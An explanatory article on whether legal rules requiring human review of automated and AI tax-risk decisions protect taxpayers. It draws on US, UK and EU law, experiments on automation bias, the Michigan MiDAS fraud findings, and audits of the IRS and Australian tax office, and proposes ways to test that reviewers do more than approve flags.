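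The manual's section on generative AI is stricter. It bars users from relying on outputs from AI systems in government business without "direct human review to confirm the veracity of the information". Confirming information takes more than approving it, so an examiner who used a chatbot to summarise the café's accounts would have to check the summary against the accounts. An employee who breaks this rule could lose his job. The words "any outputs from AI systems" could include a risk score, but the section is about generative tools. A score is also a probability, which an examiner cannot confirm the way he can confirm a figure in an account book.

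These rules would not help the café owner much in court, because US courts have generally held that the IRS manual does not have the force of law or create rights for taxpayers. If staff ignored the policy, she would still have to contest the tax itself.

### Penalties without an official

Section 6751(b) of the US tax code requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing but requires no approval for the others. Congress adopted the rule in 1998 amid concern that examiners were using penalties as bargaining chips. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the Tax Court declined to examine how thoroughly a supervisor had considered a penalty, because the statute requires only written approval.

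In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the statute's exemption for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". A married couple had claimed a large deduction on a meritless theory about "lawful money". IRS software processed their case, calculated a 20% penalty for a substantial understatement of tax and issued the notice of deficiency without an examiner's involvement. The court held that the IRS did not need a supervisor's approval because no employee had made an initial determination for a supervisor to approve.

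This makes sense for a penalty that requires only simple arithmetic. An individual's understatement normally counts as substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, and a computer can apply that test without judging the taxpayer's honesty. But an error in the tax figure can carry over into the penalty. If software wrongly added $20,000 to the café owner's tax, it could also add a $4,000 penalty. She could avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause, but she would have to respond to the notice.

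Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 limit the exemption. If the taxpayer challenges the proposed penalty or the underlying tax, and an employee considers her response before the IRS assesses the penalty, the penalty no longer counts as automatically calculated and a supervisor must approve it. A taxpayer who doesn't reply, perhaps because she has moved, might get no human review. The rule also gives the agency a reason to automate, because penalties imposed without human involvement don't need a supervisor's approval.

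### The United Kingdom's shift towards automation

UK law gives HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, broad permission to use computers. Many UK tax powers belong to "an officer", and some taxpayers argued that notices and penalties from a computer were invalid because no officer had made the decision. Tribunals accepted this argument in several cases. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which retrospectively allows HMRC to do anything an officer can do under tax law, with or without a computer.

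For many decisions, it makes little difference to fairness whether a person or a machine decides. Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, separates HMRC's mechanical powers from those that call for judgement. The £100 penalty for a late return is mechanical, since the return either arrived on time or did not. Other powers depend on what an officer thinks. An officer can correct a return if he has "reason to believe" that it is wrong, and the notice that ends an enquiry must state his conclusions.

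Section 103's effect on those powers is much less clear. A model can calculate that the café has probably underdeclared its sales, but that calculation may not amount to a reason to believe it. Nathwani recommends that Parliament expressly authorise HMRC's use of AI and specify when HMRC may not use it. He argues that a decision made by AI alone is the system's rather than the officer's, and that the government should make this change openly.

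His argument also exposes a weakness in the review reading. An officer who has to explain a decision by a model nobody can follow can only guess at what the model found. She might write that the café's takings are low for its location when the estimate depended on its rent, and the owner would then answer the wrong point. Under an evidence reading, the officer could avoid this by giving her own reasons from the till records.

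UK data protection law used to contain the same Article 22 as the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an official's signature alone does not exempt it from these rules.

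HMRC could therefore have a computer bill the café owner first and involve a person only if she objects, provided tax law allows that kind of assessment. This is a review reading in which the taxpayer has to start the review. It works for someone who reads the letter and can tell that the estimate is wrong, but someone who misses the letter gets only the automated decision.

UK taxpayers can enforce these data protection rights through the courts or complain to the regulator. Nathwani found that, as of September 2024, the government's separate AI codes were not binding, did not deal specifically with tax and gave taxpayers no enforceable rights. He proposed either tax-specific legislation or an HMRC charter on AI that taxpayers could enforce.

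### Which reading each rule supports

The table gives the closest reading of each text. "None" means the text lets a computer act without a person or further evidence.

| Rule | Stage it covers | Closest reading | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, original text | Decisions that judge a person's conduct | Unclear between review and evidence | Courts |
| US matching law of 1988 | Cuts to benefits and other adverse action after a match | Evidence | Courts, but tax administration is exempt |
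| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similar effects | Review, unless a law authorises automation | Courts and data protection authorities |
| French decision 2019-796 DC | Opening proceedings based on online data | Review, with some support for evidence | Courts |
| German Fiscal Code, sections 88(5) and 155(4) | Examining flagged returns; assessing the rest | Review for flagged cases, none for the rest | Courts, mainly through a challenge to the bill |
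| German pub ruling of 2015 | Estimating sales when the books are in order | Evidence | Courts |
| Indian circular of October 2026 | Deciding the tax and penalty | Evidence | The tax board, with some help from courts |
| IRS manual 10.24.1 | Mainly selection for audit | Review | The IRS and the Treasury |
| US tax code, section 6751(b) | Penalties | Signature, or none if a computer calculates them | Courts |
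| UK Finance Act 2020, section 103 | Any function of a tax officer | None | Not applicable |
| UK data law of 2025 | Significant automated decisions | Review when the person asks for it | Courts and the data protection regulator |

The rules written for AI mostly require a person to be involved, while the clearest evidence requirements that taxpayers can enforce in court come from older law on bookkeeping, fraud and the burden of proof. India's circular is the main exception. A café owner with a wrong tax bill would therefore usually do better to argue that the authority has not proved her sales than that it relied too heavily on a model. The second argument would also require her to know that a model was involved.

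No text in the table clearly settles what happens when a taxpayer does not reply. If the rule is read as requiring only review, an official can note that the café owner did not reply and approve the estimate. The US matching law comes closest to settling the question because it requires the agency to confirm the facts it relies on, and the agency cannot confirm how much coffee she sold from her failure to reply.

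## Do human reviewers catch wrong flags?

Most rules written for AI protect taxpayers by requiring a person to review the model's output before a decision. This helps only if the reviewer dismisses a larger share of wrong flags than of right ones. In the earlier example with the looser threshold, about 320 of every 1,000 flags point to a serious error and 680 do not. The table shows how three hypothetical reviewers would handle those 1,000 flags.

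| What the reviewer does | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 320 | 680 | 32% |
| Dismisses half at random | 160 | 340 | 32% |
| Dismisses 80% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 288 | 136 | 68% |

If reviewers dismiss a share d of the wrong flags and a share m of the right ones, review multiplies the odds that an upheld flag is right by (1 − m)/(1 − d). This factor is 4.5 for the third reviewer but only 1 for the second, although she overrules the model 500 times. She spares some honest taxpayers a bill, but she also dismisses the same share of the flags that found serious errors. How often a tax authority's staff disagree with a model therefore does not show that they can spot its mistakes.

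### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An examiner might disallow the decorator's van costs even though her mileage log is in the file. He might check only the three lines that a model suggests and miss a false claim on a fourth. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research in which experts made both kinds of mistake, and in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In one example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

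People defer to machines more in some cases than in others. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Neither experiment found automation bias when comparing an algorithm's prediction with a human expert's. But in the second, participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether that advice came from an algorithm or a person.

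If tax examiners behave this way, review could reduce the total number of wrong flags and still leave most of the remaining ones on one group. An examiner might look for an innocent explanation when a model flags a dentist, but accept the flag when it marks an unmarried father who claims a credit. Green cites evidence of something similar in American courts, where judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The Dependent Database already marks honest Black claimants more often than other honest ones, so reviewers with this habit would widen that gap.

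### An experiment with a discriminatory model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals correct a biased model. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

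The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group worked without AI, one received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and one received grades from a "generic" model that used both traits and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which model they had. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

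Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet the participants often overruled the model. Even when its overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. The model's bias still affected their choices. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. They resemble the second reviewer in the table more than the third.

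Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the biased model more often when it matched their preferences. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much when they had no model.

The researchers also deliberately gave participants the same kinds of information as the models, so nobody could seek new information by calling an applicant or checking a reference. A tax examiner who has only the return and its score is in much the same position. The experiment is little evidence of how well an examiner would do if he could ask for a mileage log.

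Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They thought they were better than a model at judging a person's particular situation, but asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule it. They also wanted to learn whether their decisions had been right. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first, which is a reason not to rely on each examiner's sense of fairness to protect taxpayers.

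### Officials and algorithms in Senegal

No published experiment appears to test whether tax examiners can tell wrong audit flags from right ones. Two field experiments in Senegal come closest, comparing tax officials with algorithms on related tasks, and they had opposite results.

In the first study, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. The formula's selections detected 89% less evasion, and inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry them out. Some of the gap may be because inspectors put less effort into cases they had not picked, but a gap this large suggests that they had information about local firms that the formula did not include.

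The second experiment, reported in *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), concerned property tax in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar with more than 41,600 properties. In a randomly assigned half of the neighbourhoods, officials judged what each property was worth. In the other half, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite data and features that officials had recorded on site. The researchers also tried an algorithm that used no information from officials, and compared all three methods with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

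Adding officials' notes to the algorithm made it less accurate, because officials had entered some features wrongly. The algorithm reduced the average error by 45% with the notes and by 56% without them, compared with officials' own judgement. Officials also valued a property 31% lower when researchers showed them its photograph and described the owner as retired, although retired people's properties were worth no less than others'.

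The property algorithm learned from 4,916 professional valuations, which are close to the right answers. The audit formula had no record of actual evasion to learn from, so it followed standard international practice. A person is more likely to improve on a model that has learned from poor labels, as many audit models have.

Officials in Dakar did best with the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. The algorithm's advantage was also much smaller where officials had met the owner. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving those properties to officials and the rest to the algorithm. For tax audits, this supports focusing staff time on cases where a conversation or visit could reveal something new, instead of dividing it evenly among all flags.

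### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides the best evidence on what human involvement does in practice. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Although MiDAS handled benefits rather than tax, it took cases from flag to penalty.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that in most MiDAS cases, no human reviewed anything. The system compared employers' and claimants' records and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the person's mailbox on the benefits website, which someone no longer claiming might never open, and allowed ten days for a reply. Next came a letter stating that the person had been charged with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began to take money from wages and tax refunds.

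The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined every fraud penalty from this period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

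Many accounts, including a University of Michigan explainer (STPP, 2024), give the system's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, which covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). The later figure of 85% is a better guide because it is based on nearly twice as many cases.

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as those that did not. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not send them cases at random. If it referred the people who had answered the questionnaire, for example, the two groups would have differed before any investigator reviewed a case. The comparison also relies on the agency's check of its own work.

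The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. A flag for overpayment could therefore have been right even though the finding of fraud was wrong.

The 9,900 reversals in the second row matter most for the sole-basis rule. A person had taken part in each of those cases, so under the signature reading, the computer's output was not the sole basis for the penalty, and the rule would have allowed it.

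*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report, helps explain why staff missed so many errors. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

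This is the same mistake as in Robodebt, over a quarter instead of a year. An investigator who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. To discover the mistake, he needs the claimant's weekly wages, which only she or her employer can supply. The agency found that many employers were reluctant to provide them, and it reversed these findings when employers did not.

Another 15% of the reversals came after staff managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency had received the information after the original decision, but nobody had gone back to the case. Staff could correct these mistakes by calling the claimant or rechecking the file, without understanding the computer system any better.

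Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), trained staff now investigate every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Money from the old findings helped the state's penalty and interest fund grow from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, so the state had little financial reason to look for mistakes. STPP reports that some of those affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

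### Can a review requirement do harm?

Green studied 41 policies and related documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such requirements can make matters worse. He cites evidence that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. If so, requiring human review makes the algorithm look safe without removing the danger that led policymakers to demand the review. Agencies then adopt systems that the public would otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of the managers who chose the system.

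Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed out its flaws, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. He argues that if an agency does not trust a model without frequent human corrections, it should improve the model or stop using it.

Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that may only confirm what the judge would have decided anyway serves no purpose.

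That objection is weaker in tax. A risk flag can be useful without influencing the bill, because the authority can use it to decide where to look. If the examiner then finds that the garage recorded 3,000 miles, he can disallow the van costs on that evidence and ignore the score. Green's dilemma still applies when the examiner has only the score, but the sole-basis rule is supposed to stop him from disallowing the costs in that case.

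The main reply to Green is that review can work if reviewers have enough time, reasons they can examine, independent evidence, and the power to overrule the model. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite similar success among child welfare experts in Britain.

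The evidence for these four conditions is uneven. Reviewers need the power to overrule, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had it and still let the bias through. Explanations of how a model works have a poor record. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and the researchers in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard bad advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. An explanation is more likely to help if it points the examiner to something checkable, such as a particular invoice.

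Independent evidence has the best support as a way to help reviewers catch wrong flags. Michigan's staff got such evidence when they reached a claimant, and officials in Dakar got it when they met an owner. Time matters largely because reviewers need it to obtain and read that evidence. An extra half-hour with the same score and tax return would probably help little.

Green wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that any human review it relies on improves the results, and to win public approval before it starts. He does not propose removing people from decisions. His proposal is compatible with the reply above, which identifies conditions under which review might work. Green would make the agency prove that its own reviewers meet them. Given Michigan's record, it is reasonable to ask this of a tax authority whose main safeguard is a human reviewer.

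### Fewer people and longer files at the IRS

The IRS has fewer people to do this work after its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026), which cites GAO. PYMNTS also reports that revenue agents can use generative AI to draft audit reports and document requests, which the agents then review and finalise.

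In *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, published in The Tax Adviser, a former IRS commissioner warns of "control dilution", which happens when AI increases the number of cases but the procedure for checking them stays the same. Suppose an employee reviews 12 taxpayer replies in a seven-hour day, spending 35 minutes on each. If software prepares the files and her target rises to 60, she has seven minutes for each. The procedure still requires her to review every case, but she no longer has time to read a 20-page reply.

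The IRS is now piloting a tool that could have this effect. In November 2026, Jim Clifford, the official in charge of return integrity, described the tool, an AI agent that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The existing models would still flag returns and sort them by the risk of fraud. The agent would then organise the letters to and from the taxpayer, read and summarise the pages she sends, and "build a case". An employee would take over when the case was ready for a decision. Clifford told FedScoop that people would always make the judgments. He didn't say when the IRS would deploy the agent, but said it would extend the tool to other areas if tests succeeded.

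Clifford's "build a case" may mean only putting a file in order, but that still changes what the employee reviews. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) gives an invented example of a woman whose refund the IRS is holding while it checks her identity. She explains that she has moved and sends her lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer as proof. The summary reads "address documents provided", and the employee keeps the hold, but the woman cannot tell whether he saw the employer's letter.

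A summary can mislead in this way even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the decorator answers a query about her mileage with a log, an invoice for a second van, and a letter explaining that she hired it for a contract two counties away. The agent writes: "Taxpayer supplied a mileage log and a vehicle invoice. Logged mileage exceeds the garage record." The summary omits the letter, which explains the difference because the garage serviced only one of the vans. An employee who relies on the summary will see her reply as confirming the flag.

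Such an omission is harder to catch than a wrong number. If the summary gave her mileage as 51,000 instead of 15,000, the figure would look odd and the employee might check the log. If the summary left out a letter, it could still read smoothly, and he would see no sign that anything was missing. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that people already struggle to tell accurate AI output from persuasive but wrong output, and here he would be judging the summary without having read the original pages. The risk is greater if the agent is given the model's reason for flagging the return, because it may pick out the pages about mileage and treat an invoice for another van as irrelevant.

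The tool could also help taxpayers. A tired employee skimming a long reply may miss the same letter, and faster handling would shorten a family's wait for its refund. An AI agent that listed every document and linked each sentence of its summary to a page would make the employee's check easier. It is not public whether the IRS's AI agent does this, and FedScoop's article does not mention whether employees will receive the original pages.

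The IRS could limit the danger by requiring employees to read the full reply before they decide against a taxpayer, but not before they clear her. Suppose a summary takes three minutes to read and a full reply takes 20. If 60 of 100 summaries suggest clearing the taxpayer, employees would spend five hours on the summaries and just over 13 on the full replies from the other 40, or about 18 hours in total. Reading all 100 replies in full would take more than 33 hours. The IRS would save nearly half the time, and no employee would refuse a refund after reading only a summary.

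## How can anyone check that the rule is kept?

A tax authority can truthfully say that a person approves every bill even if that person relies entirely on a model. An outsider can check for this by reading individual case files or testing how the whole system behaves. Tax records are confidential, so the outsider who reads a file will usually be a judge, an appeals officer or a government auditor.

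### What a case file must hold

The file should start with the model's output, including the score and any predicted amount, along with the date the model ran and its version. Agencies retrain their models, so a return that scored 0.87 in March might score 0.60 in October. An auditor who knows the version can run the return through it again and confirm the original score.

The file also needs a copy of what the reviewer saw. If her screen showed only "high risk", she had nothing to check, but if it showed "van costs high for this trade", she could work out which records to ask for. If an AI tool summarised the taxpayer's letters, the file should include both the summary and the letters so that an auditor can see what the tool left out.

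Each piece of independent evidence needs a source and a date. A printout comparing the taxpayer with similar businesses may look like separate evidence when it only repeats data the model used. A document that arrived after the decision cannot have been a basis for it.

The reviewer should record the amount, the time of the decision and the reasons, and link each reason to a document. The file should also show the outcome, including any appeal or later correction, because otherwise the authority cannot learn which of its decisions were wrong.

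With these records, an auditor can set aside everything that came from a model and check whether the remaining evidence would justify the bill. This tests a rule that requires independent evidence. If the rule requires only an official's signature, the auditor needs just a name and a date.

### Two files on the same decorator

Suppose the decorator claims $14,000 in van costs and the model predicts $6,000, a gap of $8,000. She spent $9,000 on the van and the other $5,000 on her family's car, which she should not have claimed. The table shows two ways an authority might handle her case.

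| Record | Compliant file | Non-compliant file |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Score of 0.87 and expected costs of $6,000, from version 4.2 on 3 March | Score of 0.87, with no version or date |
| Reasons shown to the reviewer | "Van costs high for this trade" | "High risk" |
| Independent evidence | Garage invoices received on 14 April, $5,000 of them for a car with a different number plate | None; the post office returned the only letter |
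| Reviewer's decision | 22 April: allow $9,000 and disallow $5,000 as private spending | "Reviewed. Costs excessive. Disallow $8,000." |
| Outcome | She agrees and pays the tax on $5,000 | She learns of the bill when the authority takes money from her bank account |

If an auditor crosses out the first two rows of the compliant file, the invoices still prove a $5,000 error. The examiner's figure also differs from the model's, which suggests he worked it out from the invoices. A matching figure would not prove he had copied it, since models are sometimes right. But if the model's exact figure appeared in nearly every bill, an auditor would have good reason to look more closely.

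Crossing out the model's output in the other file leaves only a returned letter, because "Costs excessive" just repeats the flag in different words. The flag was correct that the decorator overclaimed, but the bill overstates her error by $3,000. The authority could argue that she had to prove her costs and failed to, and in the United States that might be enough for the bill to stand. The bill would still break a rule that requires independent evidence, because a letter that never reached her is not evidence about her van.

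A complete file can still mislead, because an examiner might decide to disallow the costs based on the score and then collect invoices to support that decision. Computer logs would reveal this if they showed that he entered the amount before he opened the invoices. But logs can't show what he would have decided without the score, so the authority has to compare many cases to find that out.

### How often reviewers reject flags

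The simplest test of the whole system is to count how many flags reviewers reject. A very low rejection rate is informative if the authority also has an estimate of the model's precision. In the earlier example, 680 of every 1,000 flags pointed to no serious error. If reviewers reject only 20 of the 1,000, at least 660 wrong flags pass review.

A high rejection rate is much harder to interpret, since reviewers may be rejecting flags at random. The rate is also easy to manipulate. Managers who want to show that staff think independently can set a target for rejections, and staff can meet it by dismissing small cases they would rather not work on.

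### Planting false flags

An authority can measure its reviewers' mistakes directly by inserting flags it knows are false. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to their X-rays. A tax authority could take returns that passed a random audit, pick those its model rates as high-risk, and mix them in with real cases.

Suppose a checker plants 200 falsely flagged returns among 2,000 flags from real cases, and reviewers uphold 60 of the planted flags. The checker can estimate that reviewers uphold about 30% of false flags of this kind, with a sampling range of roughly 24% to 36%. The checker should also plant returns with known errors, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect result.

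The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. If the authority uses ordinary-looking returns, reviewers will easily reject the flags, and the test will overstate how well they review. Some of the returns counted as correct may contain errors that the random audit missed. Staff who know about the test may also take more care while it lasts.

This method cannot easily test the most valuable part of a review, contact with the taxpayer, because the authority should not frighten a real person with a letter about a made-up suspicion. It could give reviewers the documents the taxpayer sent in an earlier audit, but then it would not learn whether the reviewers would have thought to ask for them.

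### Reviewing cases without the score

A blind review shows how much the score itself influences decisions. The authority randomly chooses which files to send to reviewers with the score and which to send without it. If reviewers uphold 160 of 200 cases when they see the score and 110 of 200 when they don't, the score raises the rate by 25 percentage points, give or take about nine points.

The authority has to hide both the flag and the risk score from reviewers. If reviewers receive only files the model flagged, they will know that each taxpayer is under suspicion. Mixing in some unflagged returns solves this problem.

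A gap of 25 points would show that the score influences reviewers, but not that it misleads them, because reviewers without it might have missed real errors. To find out, the authority would need to audit a sample from each group thoroughly. Blind review also cannot undo the model's earlier influence on a file. If an examiner asked only about the van because the model flagged it, a second reviewer will see van invoices and nothing about the decorator's other costs.

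### Comparing audit results

Random audits can show whether flags do better than chance. Roughly half of the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 ended without a change. If about half of the audits that began with a flag also ended that way, the flags would be no better than random selection at finding returns with errors, though they might still find larger errors.

The comparison is uneven because random audits are much more thorough than ordinary ones. Small samples also limit what it can show about particular groups. The IRS's random audits now include fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. A rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points in a sample of 500 and about 14 points in a subgroup of 50.

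More importantly, this comparison tests whether the model is accurate, not whether the authority keeps the rule. A very accurate model could do well even if the authority sent bills based on the model's output alone.

The IRS publishes no-change rates by type of return. If it published them by source of selection, outsiders could see whether AI-selected audits do better than those chosen by staff, tip-offs or older formulas. In May 2025 TIGTA recommended a plan for measuring whether the newer models deliver their expected benefits, and a federal website lists the recommendation as open.

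A no-change rate by source would still hide the problem in the decorator's second file, which counts as a success because the audit changed her tax. Suppose an AI model selects 1,000 returns for audit. 130 audits end without a change, 470 lead to a change after an examiner looks at evidence, and 400 lead to a change by default because nobody replied. The no-change rate is 13%, or 22% if the authority leaves out the cases with no reply. An authority that wants outsiders to check the sole-basis rule should therefore publish the number of default assessments separately.

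### What auditors found at the IRS

Official auditors have so far focused on the documents that agencies keep about their models, which is a step before any of these tests. In September 2026, TIGTA reported on five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose its workload. According to ExecutiveGov, the IRS had no documented impact assessment for two of them and had assessed the other three under older federal guidance. These assessments are meant to describe a system's purpose, data quality and possible effects on people.

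Only one of the five had documents on data testing. IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data for all five and found it fit for use. That may be true, but outsiders can't confirm an undocumented check, and the next team to work on the model can't repeat it. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers agreed better records would probably improve their risk decisions but had not made the records a priority.

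All five uses draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse, a central store of tax data. ExecutiveGov reports that the warehouse's internal web page advises staff not to rely on the warehouse in place of the original systems for operational decisions. An error that researchers can tolerate in a large dataset can put an honest person under audit. If a model flags the decorator because of a faulty entry in the warehouse, an examiner who looks up the same entry there will appear to confirm the flag, but the lookup isn't independent evidence.

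Federal agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, and were supposed to stop using any AI that did not meet them. The IRS research office said it was still waiting in July for the Treasury's guidance on how to comply. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026 for uses it described as "currently deployed", so it evidently did not plan to stop all of them before then. It said it had introduced standard data checks on 13 July.

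In March 2026, GAO reported at least one fault in 62 entries in the IRS's internal AI inventory, which listed 126 active uses. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. These gaps make it harder to decide which models to check first, though they do not show that any model works badly.

The IRS built a model to help select returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose returns for ordinary audits. The inventory listed all three uses as one entry. IRS officials saw no need to list them separately because the uses had a similar goal. GAO disagreed because each unit deals with different taxpayers, and a new setting can bring new risks. A model that ranks returns well for research may do worse on the returns another unit handles. A case file that gave only the model's name would not show whether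 anyone had tested the model for the unit using it.

The IRS also weakened its own checks in 2025. Early that year, it suspended quality reviews of the inventory after the team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. In March, it stopped reviewing AI uses centrally, citing changes in federal guidance. Its February 2026 policy brought back independent expert review for high-impact uses.

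IRS officials responsible for a contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, told GAO they had not realised that its service included AI. A procurement official said the IRS had yet to check thousands of contract documents for other uses of AI. A tax authority that does not know which of its tools use AI cannot reliably say that AI was not the sole basis for a decision. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

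### The Australian tax office's assurance

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) says that its models identify possible non-compliance "for human review" and that a decision that affects a taxpayer "is always made by a human". The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits federal bodies for parliament, quotes this statement in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), its first audit of an agency's AI governance.

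The audit gives the statement some support. ANAO reports that none of the 43 AI models the ATO had built itself and was using in May 2024 made fully automated decisions. But it found that 74% of them (about 32) had no completed data ethics assessment, which the ATO's own rules required. It also found no evidence of structured, regular monitoring of the models in use.

The ANAO looked more closely at 14 models that the ATO had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. The ATO had mostly defined the problem each model was meant to solve, but its testing practices varied and its records of decisions had gaps. It had done some monitoring of another group of models, which check claims for work-related expenses. However, its regular reports had no figures from before it introduced those models, so they could not show what difference the models had made.

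The ATO's assurance also depends on how it defines "AI" and "decision". It does not count systems that follow human-written rules as AI, so it could use a Robodebt-style averaging formula to issue debts automatically and its statement about AI would still be true. The meaning of "decision" is also open to interpretation. The ANAO discusses automated actions by the 43 models separately from automated decisions, and an action such as holding a refund can hurt a taxpayer before anyone makes a formal decision.

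The statement also doesn't cover how people decide. If the models flagged 10,000 expense claims and officers adjusted 9,800 of them by exactly the amount the models suggested, it would still be true that a person had made every decision.

To check the assurance, an auditor would first need a list of every action the ATO's systems take without human involvement, including letters, holds and adjustments, whether or not the ATO calls the system AI. The auditor could then draw a random sample of closed cases that began with a flag and check each file for evidence that did not come from the model. To test whether officers do more than approve flags, the auditor could measure how often they reject each model's flags, and plant false flags to see whether officers catch them.

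The audit was not designed to do this. It set out to assess the ATO's arrangements for adopting AI, and the ANAO says it is still building the skills for more technical audits of how AI tools work in practice. GAO's report on the IRS similarly focused on inventories, staffing and management. Both audits show where an agency could not prove that it was using AI properly, but they do not show that it broke a sole-basis rule.

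The ATO accepted all seven of the ANAO's recommendations (ATO, 2025). One was that the ATO specify what makes its models reproducible and auditable, which would help an auditor recreate an old score. The ATO planned to have a system for monitoring all its models by December 2026. The deadline for its AI policy had already slipped from 2024 to December 2025.

### Secrecy and explanations

PYMNTS reports that the IRS keeps its criteria for selecting returns secret so that evaders cannot use them to avoid detection. Section 6103 of the tax code exempts these criteria from any legal disclosure requirement if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

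The decorator can usually challenge her bill without knowing the standards, but cannot easily argue that the authority broke a sole-basis rule unless she knows that a model flagged her. In her second file, the authority might tell her in the notice only that her costs were excessive, and she could reasonably assume that a person had reached that view.

TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), an article from a Texas accountants' body, argues that secrecy may be appropriate for law enforcement but "should not be a blanket rule". It also complains that the IRS no longer publishes a list of its AI uses. That complaint is too harsh, because in the same month the Treasury published a list with 61 IRS uses. The article's complaint that little is known about specific algorithms is fairer, because a short inventory entry doesn't show how often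 a model is wrong.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict between secrecy and explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

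For the decorator, an explanation of that kind might be: "The model would not have flagged your return if your van costs had been below $9,500." This would help her see what to check, but also show a dishonest trader how much he could claim without being flagged. Making explanations more useful to honest taxpayers before their next return is due may also make them more useful to evaders.

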